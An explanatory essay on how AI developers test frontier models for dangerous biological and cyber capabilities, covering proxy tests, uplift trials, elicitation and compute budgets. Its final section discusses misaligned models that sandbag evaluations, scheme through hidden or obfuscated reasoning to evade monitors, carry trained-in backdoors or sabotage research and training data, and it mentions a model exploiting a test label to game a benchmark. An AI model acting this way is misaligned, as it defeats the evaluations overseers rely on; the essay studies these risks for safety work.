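The new wording gives evaluators a clearer target than "significantly help", but it seems to exclude some help that the old wording covered. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the new threshold, while also finding that it could probably speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success", which seems to be significant help. In a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic says the new wording clarifies what it had always intended, and that its earlier arguments that models were below the threshold would still work. That may be right for those models, but the wording appears to affect whether Mythos 5 is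 below the threshold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the narrower focus in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He considers the replacement of scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario, but worries about "looking only at that path". A team that already includes a world-leading specialist, for example, doesn't need a model to replace one. It could still use the model to work faster or recover from mistakes, and the threshold would not cover this help.

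Mowshowitz is more open to bottleneck analysis for weapons production than for misaligned AI, because he thinks the routes to a weapon may be few enough to list and check. He also shares some of Anthropic's reasons for caring about substitution. A model that made people 1.42 times as effective would not worry him much, but one that let them do something previously impossible would.

But he thinks Anthropic puts too much weight on long interactions with a model. An attacker might be missing only one or two things, and a single conversation could supply them. Tests of whether a model can guide a team through a whole project could miss this risk, because a model that is unreliable over weeks of work might still give the one answer the attacker needs.

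Anthropic still treated the route outside its threshold as potentially harmful. It released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with new classifiers (automated filters) that restrict advanced biology research, and began offering the unrestricted biological abilities only to vetted users.

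## Choosing tests that stand in for the dangerous task

A developer that has identified a bottleneck ability still has to test for it without making a weapon or attacking a real company. Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory work or breaking into a practice network.

### What failing a proxy has to imply

For a failure to be reassuring, the proxy has to be something the model could do if it could do the harm:

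$$\text{can do the harm} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{can do the proxy}$$

A model that fails the proxy task therefore can't do the dangerous task, but a model that passes may still be unable to do it. Similarly, someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length couldn't swim the Channel either.

If a proxy test is harder than the dangerous task, or requires different skills, a model can fail the test and still be able to do the task. Similarly, most people who can swim the English Channel would fail to qualify for the Olympics, and they may also be bad at diving.

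One of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) seems to have had this problem. OpenAI gave the model sets of five very similar protein designs, only one of which bound to its target, and asked which ones did. Astra scored 0.0%. Picking one design at random would be right 20% of the time, so the zero probably has something to do with how the model answered, such as naming several designs or none. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models had designed proteins themselves and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the 0.0% that GPT-6 models were useless for protein design.

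In practice, no proxy is perfect, and a dangerous model will sometimes fail an easy task. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and they can give it either an easy proxy or a hard one. With these invented pass rates, Bayes' rule gives the chance of danger after each result:

| Proxy | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
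|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 3% | 28% |
| Hard | 40% | 1% | 13% | 91% |

Failing an easy proxy task is much more reassuring than failing a hard one. Hard proxies are better for showing that a model is dangerous. However, models soon pass easy proxies, and the developer then has no inability argument left. So a developer wants the hardest task that nearly every dangerous model would still pass.

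### What each kind of test can rule out

| Kind of test | What a failure can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model supplying knowledge that the harm requires | Help that does not depend on that knowledge |
| Hands-off agent task | The model doing the task alone | A person helping at the point where the model got stuck |
| Simulated network | The model carrying out a whole attack alone | An expert using the model for one stage |
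| Expert red teaming | These experts getting dangerous help with the methods they tried | Other people and other methods |
| Uplift trial | Uplift too large for the trial to have missed, for people like the participants | More skilled users, longer projects and newer models |

Each of these failures also has to be a real one, and not the result of a broken tool or a half-hearted attempt.

A test without human help is the right choice when the claim is about what a model can do alone. OpenAI's two main capability thresholds are High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI ruled out Critical because GPT-5.6 Sol, given a great deal of computing power, never produced a complete working attack on the hardened software it was tested against.

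The same failure would be poor evidence that the model could not help an expert. OpenAI found that Sol's main weakness was judgement, such as deciding which promising leads deserved more work. A human expert could supply that judgement, and Sol had already found credible flaws and partly exploited some of them.

GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, did not need the expert. OpenAI had its own specialists supervise tests on a browser and an operating system but forbade them to offer ideas. Astra broke the browser's defences after 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, and OpenAI rated the model Critical.

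Tests on simulated networks, such as the 13 attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete, also require the model to join many steps together. A skilled attacker could do that part for the model.

Red teaming can cover people as well as models, but the result depends heavily on which people take part and what they try. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a pilot in which two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. They tried to get ideas for new threats from it with short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is some evidence that a person with no ideas won't get good ones by asking vaguely, but it is little evidence about a person who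 already has a good idea and wants help with the details.

### Epoch AI's review of biorisk tests

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the published biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had tested for biological risk.

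By June 2025, models were scoring near the top on two of the three most common question sets. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. Models have since scored far above experts on that test too. SecureBio, the nonprofit that created it, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

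Ho and Berg concluded that low scores on such tests are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while high scores are "highly ambiguous". This treats a high score as a necessary condition for being dangerous, but I think low scores are reassuring only if the questions are easier than the dangerous work. In ProtocolQA, a common question set, the model has to find errors that were added to published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. A model that misses the errors might still be a great help to an attacker who has looked it up.

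They also found that companies published too little about their other tests for outsiders to judge those tests. For one trial, Anthropic reported a baseline of 25% for participants without the model and a danger threshold of five times that, or 125%. Nobody could reach that threshold if scores are capped at 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether they are.

The tests also barely covered manual skill or access to a laboratory, which skeptics consider the main obstacles. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to turn on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger. They thought settling the matter would probably take trials in real laboratories.

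### Two trials with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They brought 153 people with little laboratory experience into a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly gave 77 participants the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Without instruction in the techniques, participants had to work out how to do five tasks that used a harmless virus and resembled the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

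The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so the result doesn't rule out that AI helps novices in the lab. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

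Other results in the trial suggest some uplift. 68.8% of participants with the models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The group with the models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. I think a modest benefit is more likely than none.

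An inability argument depends on the upper end of the interval. This trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices like these five times as likely to succeed, which is enough if the threat model becomes worrying only at that point, but it can't settle the question if a doubling would be worrying.

Smaller trials are much worse. Suppose eight people take part, four with a model and four without, and the model triples the success rate from 25% to 75%. With groups this small, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people with the model succeed and all four without it fail. The chance of that is

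$$0.75^4 \times 0.75^4 \approx 0.10$$

So nine times out of ten, the trial would find "no significant effect" of a model that tripled people's chances.

A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but the participants might still differ from the people in the threat model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of those with access to the models never showed them a picture of their work, and nobody could study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined attacker might do much better. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. In that respect the trial was easier than the real task, as a proxy should be. The difference between participants and attackers is the more serious problem, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

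The trial also complicates the debate about tacit knowledge. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, a task expected to be hard because it relies on skills that people normally learn from a mentor. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could remove these errors even if the novices' manual skills stayed the same.

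In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied novices doing biology on a computer, with models of roughly the same generation. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions, alternating between having the models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible.

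The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the ratio of their results would be meaningless. Still, the contrast suggests that a large gain in answering questions can become much smaller in laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so trials with novices can miss help that the model could already give to someone better at prompting it.

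### How experts' scores become a pass mark

A score of 43.5% is neither safe nor dangerous until someone decides what score would be worrying. Developers often do this by giving the test to experts. These are the marks that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 on four tests of laboratory knowledge, with the best score from any of the new models:

| Test | Where the mark comes from | Pass mark | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
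| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published procedures | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 43.5% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| Tacit knowledge | Consensus of experts | 80% | 84.1% |

The first three marks are at about the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, so roughly four in five of the experts would fail. Many of these trained scientists could presumably do the laboratory work in question, so passing can't be necessary for doing it. A model could also help a novice without being as good as a top expert. For a threat model about novices, it would make more sense to compare the model with what novices manage using only the internet, as the cyber template does.

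High pass marks are less of a problem when a model meets them, as the GPT-5.6 models did on three of the four tests, because passing is then a good reason for caution. But a developer that had run only the test with published procedures could have reported that its model was below expert level and drawn the wrong conclusion.

The marks are also less precise than their decimal places suggest, because with 12 scientists the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the best two or three. Whether the earlier GPT-5.4 passed the tacit-knowledge test also depended on how refusals were scored. It got 65% if they counted as wrong answers and 83.8% if they counted as right ones. For an inability argument, counting refusals as right is safer, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacked the answer.

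Where no human baseline exists, OpenAI has relied more on opinion. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), from June, set the threshold at 50% for the protein-binding test and at an 80% win rate over a free design tool for a DNA-design test. About a month later, the GPT-5.6 card changed these to 30% and 90%, citing a survey of 20 experts. GPT-5.6 Sol was far below all of these thresholds, so the changes did not affect its result, but they could have decided the result for a model closer to the thresholds.

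### What OpenAI's newest system cards test

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists eight biological tests for the company's latest biology research model. Four are familiar tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The other four cover predictions about proteins and viruses, including how coronaviruses enter cells and how viruses that infect bacteria evolve.

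OpenAI had already used those last two as proxies for the Critical level in biology when it tested GPT-6 Astra. On the coronavirus test, Astra scored 0.42, or 0.45 in a version trained not to refuse, against a mark of 0.75. It also fell short on the evolution test. OpenAI says these marks were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledges the evolution test is not directly relevant to threats, since the viruses don't infect people. I doubt that passing either test is a necessary condition, because a well-funded team could make up for a model's poor predictions by running more experiments.

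OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) sorts the biological tests into those for the High capability level, those for the Critical level and those that are only informational. The most unusual new test is a simulated laboratory built by Sequitur Research. Turner reports that the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory, and nobody could steer the model after it started. It had to operate the instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes.

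A simulation like this tests planning and recovery over a long project, which question sets can't do. It also matters for the argument about manual skill, because a novice wouldn't have to do the manual work in an automated laboratory. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, so the task was easier in that respect than it would be for most attackers. But the model could also fail because the simulator rejected a step that would work in reality, or because no person was there to help. OpenAI has no threshold for this test yet, so it can't use the result to rule anything out.

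Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated both models High in biology. By his reading, scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose a little on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is "not so confident that they don't", partly because he worries that they may be holding back.

### The incentive to choose tests the model will fail

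A company has to add safeguards if it finds a dangerous ability, so it has a reason to test too little, as Ho and Berg point out. It also has a reason to prefer tests its model will fail.

Even a developer acting in good faith can end up with tests that are too hard to show inability. When models get top marks on a test, evaluators replace it with a harder one, because the old one no longer measures progress. After a few rounds, the developer has a collection of tests that its newest model fails, because they were chosen to be hard.

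OpenAI's recent choices of tests can't be explained purely as an attempt to make its models look safe. It retired the protein-binding and DNA-design tests even though Astra had failed both. In the protein-binding test, some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test software that each set contained exactly one correct answer. In the DNA-design test, OpenAI was scoring designs against another model's predictions rather than laboratory results. In cybersecurity, it dropped tests that had become too easy and then concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Still, Astra also fails the replacement biology tests, and the claim that a dangerous model would pass them rests mostly on expert judgement.

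Before looking at the model's score, developers could give each proxy test to people who have done comparable legitimate work. If most of those people fail, the proxy is too hard to support an inability argument.

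## Drawing out the model's best performance

A model can fail a well-chosen test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. It might refuse, lack a tool it needed, or run out of computing budget. Elicitation means removing these obstacles so that the score reflects the best the model can do. When evaluators do too little of it, a developer can mistake a low score on a badly run test for evidence of inability, as could have happened with GPT-4 Turbo before it got a better scaffold.

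For a model that is trying to succeed (sandbagging is a separate problem), a thorough procedure looks like this:

1. Start with a version of the model that does not refuse.
2. Divide the tasks into a development set, for improving prompts and tools, and a test set that nobody touches until the improvements are finished.
3. Run the development tasks, read the transcripts, and fix whatever is easy to fix.
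4. Raise the computing budget until scores level off.
5. Fine-tune the model on good demonstrations of similar tasks.
6. Run the test set, read every failed attempt, and give the records to an independent reviewer.

The two sets have to be separate because evaluators can easily end up with prompts that suit only the tasks they practised on. Those prompts might even make the model worse at other tasks.

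### How much effort is enough

Evaluators can always try one more prompt, so they need a standard for when to stop. For an inability argument, they should draw out at least as much capability as the attacker in the threat model could. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort from evaluators when the attacker is unsophisticated, but want state-of-the-art elicitation when the attacker is sophisticated. Evaluators would then combine prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and ideally stop only when no known approach would predictably improve performance much. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards of AI agents to learn which techniques work best, though some people keep their best techniques secret.

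A novice will probably type ordinary requests into a chat window or download a popular agent, so evaluators don't need to build anything more elaborate to imitate one. A state could build its own scaffold, fine-tune stolen weights, and train the model on private data, such as a secret database of software flaws. The developer knows its model better than a state does, but it can't reproduce the state's private data, so it can't claim to have matched a state in every respect and has to keep a safety margin.

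However, even a novice can afford a lot of computing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. The data analyst in the cyber template, who has $1,000, could buy 25 million of them. Evaluators who allow one million tokens per attempt underestimate what this novice could do, even if their prompts are realistic.

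### METR's guidelines

METR (2024), an independent evaluator of AI models, published guidelines for measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement. Evaluators don't have to make all the improvements themselves. Instead, they sort the model's failures by how easy they would be to fix:

- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model refuses, for example, or the software cuts off its instructions.
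- A *real* failure has no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept, or lose track of earlier information during a long task.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy fix that could cause problems on other tasks. A model that checks every step might run out of budget, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

Evaluators try to fix all of these on the development set. They can stop once no spurious failures remain and they have addressed every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five biggest causes.

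On the test set, evaluators count real failures as failures. When a failure is spurious, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the attempt as a success. Suppose a model completes 30 of 50 tasks, and evaluators classify eight of the failures as spurious and 12 as real. Counting the eight as successes gives a score of 38. The score after proper fixes would probably be between 30 and 38, since some of the eight attempts might have failed later anyway. If the danger threshold is 35, a developer arguing inability has to rerun the eight tasks or accept 38 as the score.

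Faulty grading can also make a model look less capable than it is. In May 2026, Anthropic reported a test of whether models could design DNA that gets past screening by DNA synthesis companies. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten targets, while the generally stronger Claude Mythos Preview succeeded for none. Anthropic concluded that the grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only the scores would have thought the stronger model lacked the ability. Anthropic said it did not rely on this test for its threshold decisions.

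A more recent exercise, in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan biological research, is harder to judge. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, and not necessarily to the model's ability. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators would fix such problems and run the exercise again. Anthropic also found that the model made many errors of judgement, so the tools may explain only part of the low scores.

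METR wants an outside reviewer to read the transcripts and check that every failed attempt has an explanation. The evaluators also have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR also suggests testing the procedure on a familiar model or on a "password-locked" one, which shows a certain ability only when given a password.

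METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure it describes behave as expected. Sorting failures into fixable and real ones also takes some judgement. An evaluator who classifies a fixable failure as real will underestimate the model, and a developer that wants to release the model has an incentive to classify failures this way.

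Time is another difficulty. In its overview of these resources, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month. Evaluators often get less time. After ten days with OpenAI's o1 model, METR's own team still saw many failures that looked fixable and could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

### What a larger computing budget adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores rise when models can use more tokens. The team, based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than usual. The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and submit as many answers as they liked.

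| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

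The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The two smallest gains also mean different things, because McFadyen and colleagues did not quite double the usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro, which was already large, while HealthBench scores stayed almost flat through a 600-fold increase. Yet the best of a model's repeated HealthBench answers scored about 14 points higher than its first, so something other than a larger budget might still help.

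The cyber results are more worrying for inability arguments. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, all ten models tested were still improving when the budget ran out, so even that budget gave only a lower bound on what they could do. Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets by solving harder tasks, so a developer that keeps using the same small budget could miss much of the progress from one model to the next.

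To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{score at full budget} - \text{score at half budget}}{\log_{10} 2}$$

This estimates how many points a tenfold increase in budget would add at the current rate. They count a curve as level if the estimate is below 1 point, so the last doubling must have added less than about 0.3 points.

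That sounds strict, but it can't make up for a small test. Each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 attempts, five at each problem. Suppose doubling the budget really would turn 4% of attempts from failures into successes. If attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no such success in 60 is

$$0.96^{60} \approx 0.09$$

The curve would look completely flat about one time in 11 despite a real gain of 4 points. In practice the chance is probably higher, because five attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A developer that relies on a flat curve should say how large a gain its test could have missed.

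Feedback also affects how well models perform. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 when they didn't. Evaluators should give the model whatever feedback an attacker would have. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether the attack worked, while someone following unfamiliar laboratory advice may not find out for weeks.

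Testing at these budgets is expensive. Five attempts at each of the 71 cyber challenges could use 17.75 billion tokens per model if every attempt ran to the limit. Even if every token were billed at Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million, which is lower than its output price, the tests would cost $142,000. An attacker has to pay for only one success, so evaluators can easily spend much more in total than an attacker while giving the model a smaller budget for each task.

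### When tools and fine-tuning don't help

Evaluators can't assume that a model performs best when it has every available tool. In another of Anthropic's tests from May 2026, models had to predict which modified versions of a harmless virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the model had | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
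|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 0.798 | 0.837 |
| A specialised protein model | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Two public data sets for training its own protein model | 0.746 | 0.833 |

The specialised protein model raised Opus 4.8's score, but the training data lowered it. Mythos Preview scored about the same each time. An evaluator who had tried only the set-up with training data would have underestimated Opus 4.8 and couldn't have known it from that one score. METR recommends running several versions and using the best, or explaining why the chosen ones should perform best. Evaluators need to repeat this for each new model, since a set-up that suits one may not suit the next.

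Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal an ability, for instance when the demonstrations show a method that doesn't suit the model. Similarly, a person who tries to learn to swim by copying an Olympic butterfly swimmer might conclude that they can't swim. Goemans and colleagues add that the model may not learn from the training, or may learn the practice tasks without getting better at new ones. A state with better data might bring out an ability that the evaluators missed.

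Evaluators can detect some of these problems by testing the fine-tuned model on its practice tasks and on close variations of them. If the model fails on these, the training may not have worked, and a failure on the real test adds little evidence of inability.

Removing refusals doesn't always produce the model's best performance. It barely changed GPT-6 Astra's score on the coronavirus test, and Anthropic found that a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 designed not to refuse still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Evaluators should therefore also test the ordinary version and, on tasks it doesn't refuse, use the higher of the two scores.

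### The RNA design task

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a test in which a model or a person receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment. The model or person then has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Anthropic considers this an early indicator of the ability to design novel biological sequences, and describes it as "necessary but insufficient" for that ability.

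Dyno Therapeutics had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens.

In September 2026, outside reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and worried that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's best performance. They valued a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour and a million tokens at $50. At those rates, two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, which is a larger gap than the reviewers estimated. Counting the cost of the graphics processor would narrow the gap.

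The reviewers were right to question the budget, but matching what was spent on the human participants would not have been enough for an inability argument about Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. The team considered in that threshold might have millions of dollars. It could spend $50,000 on tokens for this one task, a thousand times what each attempt by Mythos 5.1 could cost. Equal spending would be a fair way to decide whether a model or a scientist is better value, which is a different question.

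The low budget probably didn't lead Anthropic to the wrong conclusion, though. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 matched the top human performers even with one million tokens, so this test gave no evidence of inability that a larger budget could have overturned. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly because expert red teaming found weaknesses, such as a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement.

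The red teaming has a more serious elicitation problem. The experts generally used an earlier version of the model that did not refuse requests, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were "somewhat more pronounced" than the final model's. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and still considered the results relevant, but said the difference modestly reduced its confidence. Better elicitation could have weakened the main evidence for the inability claim.

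Anthropic ran a version of the RNA task with a larger budget, giving models 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens, and eight graded reports of earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its first scores were not its best. The extra time, the extra tokens and the earlier reports could each have caused the improvement.

To test whether the original token budget limited the score, Anthropic could run Mythos 5.1 on the same task with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 million tokens, raising the time limit in step and changing nothing else. Thirty attempts at each budget would cost at most $94,500 at $50 per million tokens. If scores stayed level from one million tokens onward, within a margin too small to matter, the original budget was adequate for that set-up. If they rose and then levelled off at eight million, Anthropic could report the score at that level. If they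 were still rising at 32 million, Anthropic would have only a lower bound on the model's best performance and would need to test larger budgets, towards what a well-funded team could afford.

The curve should show the best attempts as well as the average. A team with a laboratory could make many of the designed sequences, measure them and keep the best one, so an occasional excellent design matters more than a mediocre average.

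### Signs that elicitation was too weak

These signs don't prove that a model could have done better, but each of them calls for an explanation before anyone relies on the result:

- The report gives a score at only one computing budget, or scores were still rising at the largest.
- The attacker in the threat model could afford a larger budget than the model had.
- Failed attempts include refusals, crashes, time limits or broken tools, or the model gave up with most of its budget left.
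- The model often fails easy tasks, or an older and generally weaker model does better.
- Scores on the same task vary wildly. METR's example is a model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six attempts.
- The model does much better on the development set than on the test set, which suggests that the prompts or training suit only the practice tasks.
- A few days of work on the scaffold raised the score a lot, and then the evaluators ran out of time.
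- The score fell after evaluators excluded or reran some attempts. METR treats a large fall as evidence that someone is gaming the test.
- Fine-tuning made no difference, and nobody checked whether the model had learned the practice tasks.
- Nobody outside the developer has read the transcripts or tried to beat the score.

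## Showing that a misaligned model could not cause catastrophe

Evaluators who draw out a model's best performance usually assume that the model is trying to succeed. A misaligned model, which pursues aims its developer did not intend, might have a reason to fail. So the model may be able to influence the evidence its developer uses to argue that it could not cause a catastrophe.

### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm

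Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned aims. They break down the chance that it leads to an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

$$P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{unacceptable outcome} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

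A developer can argue *scheming inability*, meaning that the first factor is small because the model can't scheme, or *harm inability*, meaning that the last factor is small because the model couldn't do serious harm even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. The middle factor concerns the model's aims, and Balesni and colleagues think the science of alignment is too young to be the main basis for a safety case.

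To scheme, a model first has to realise that someone with opposing aims has some control over whether it gets what it wants. It then has to see that it should play along for now, escape or disable the oversight, or change the other party's aims, and it has to carry this out. Balesni and colleagues distinguish three forms of this reasoning by how easily someone could detect it:

- *Visible* reasoning appears in the model's output, where a person or another AI system can easily spot it.
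- *Obfuscated* reasoning also appears in the output, but in a disguised form that a monitor could miss.
- *Hidden* reasoning doesn't appear in any output that the developer can see. The model might do all of it in its internal activity.

Even a model that can't scheme could do covert harm if somebody trained it to. In earlier experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions. A model can follow such training without being able to come up with the plan itself. A developer who argues that a model can't scheme therefore also has to show that nobody has tampered with the training data, or that tampering would not matter.

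To argue harm inability, developers can reuse many of their misuse tests, such as those for cyberattacks and weapons. Balesni and colleagues add three abilities that misuse tests usually leave out: sabotaging AI systems, sabotaging AI research, and persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. Developers can also limit the claim to one setting. For example, a model that is very good at persuasion can't persuade anyone if all it can do is sort messages into two folders.

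Both claims fail in a hypothetical example from Balesni and colleagues, with invented test results, even though the agent is far from superhuman. A company wants an AI agent to build data sets for training other models, with little supervision. The agent can do tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours, a level they expected developers to reach by early 2026. It does well on most tests of its ability to scheme using visible reasoning, and nobody will read all of its reasoning on the job, so the developer can't claim scheming inability. The developer can't claim harm inability either, because the agent passes many of the sabotage tests. When evaluators simulate the job and instruct it to corrupt the data, it succeeds about half the time.

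### Why misuse claims are easier

The risk of misuse depends on how much attackers can get out of a model. If a model hid its knowledge of virology from everyone, it would be no more use to terrorists than to evaluators. But a misaligned model could use an ability that it has never shown to anybody. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators might be able to rule out some misuse by getting more out of a model than attackers can, but that isn't enough to rule out harm that a misaligned model causes on its own.

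A failed test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model may be sandbagging. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A model without the ability fails the test 99% of the time. A model with it fails 5% of the time if it tries and 90% of the time if it sandbags. If a model with the ability would try, a failure cuts the chance that the tested model has it from 30% to about 2%. If it would sandbag, the chance falls only to 28%. Harm inability is a claim about a model that is scheming, so evaluators have to use the 28% unless they can show that the model was trying.

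Criminals usually can't misuse a model before its release unless they steal it, but a scheming model could sabotage research or corrupt its successor's training data while only the developer's staff are using it. Balesni and colleagues therefore want the argument to cover training, testing and internal use as well as public release.

They suggest three ways to argue that a model was not sandbagging. The developer can show that the model can't sandbag, that monitoring would have revealed an intention to sandbag, or that some measure such as fine-tuning prevented it. They say that such monitoring is currently impossible if the model can scheme in hidden reasoning.

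The argument that a model can't sandbag can easily become circular. If a model fails a test of scheming ability, evaluators can't rule out sandbagging by assuming the model is too weak to scheme, because the test was supposed to establish that.

Developers can reduce this problem by testing a series of models at regular steps in general ability. If scores on a dangerous task rise steadily and then drop for a stronger model, the developer should investigate. Very weak models are unlikely to be sandbagging, so the early scores are fairly trustworthy. But the method assumes that the dangerous ability grows predictably and that the models differ only in size and computing power. It would also miss a model that held back just enough to stay on the trend.

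### Google DeepMind's stealth and awareness tests

In September 2025, Google described exploratory thresholds for misalignment in its framework, based on a level of "instrumental reasoning" that could let a model undermine human control if nobody took extra precautions. Google called these thresholds illustrative and did not attach explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

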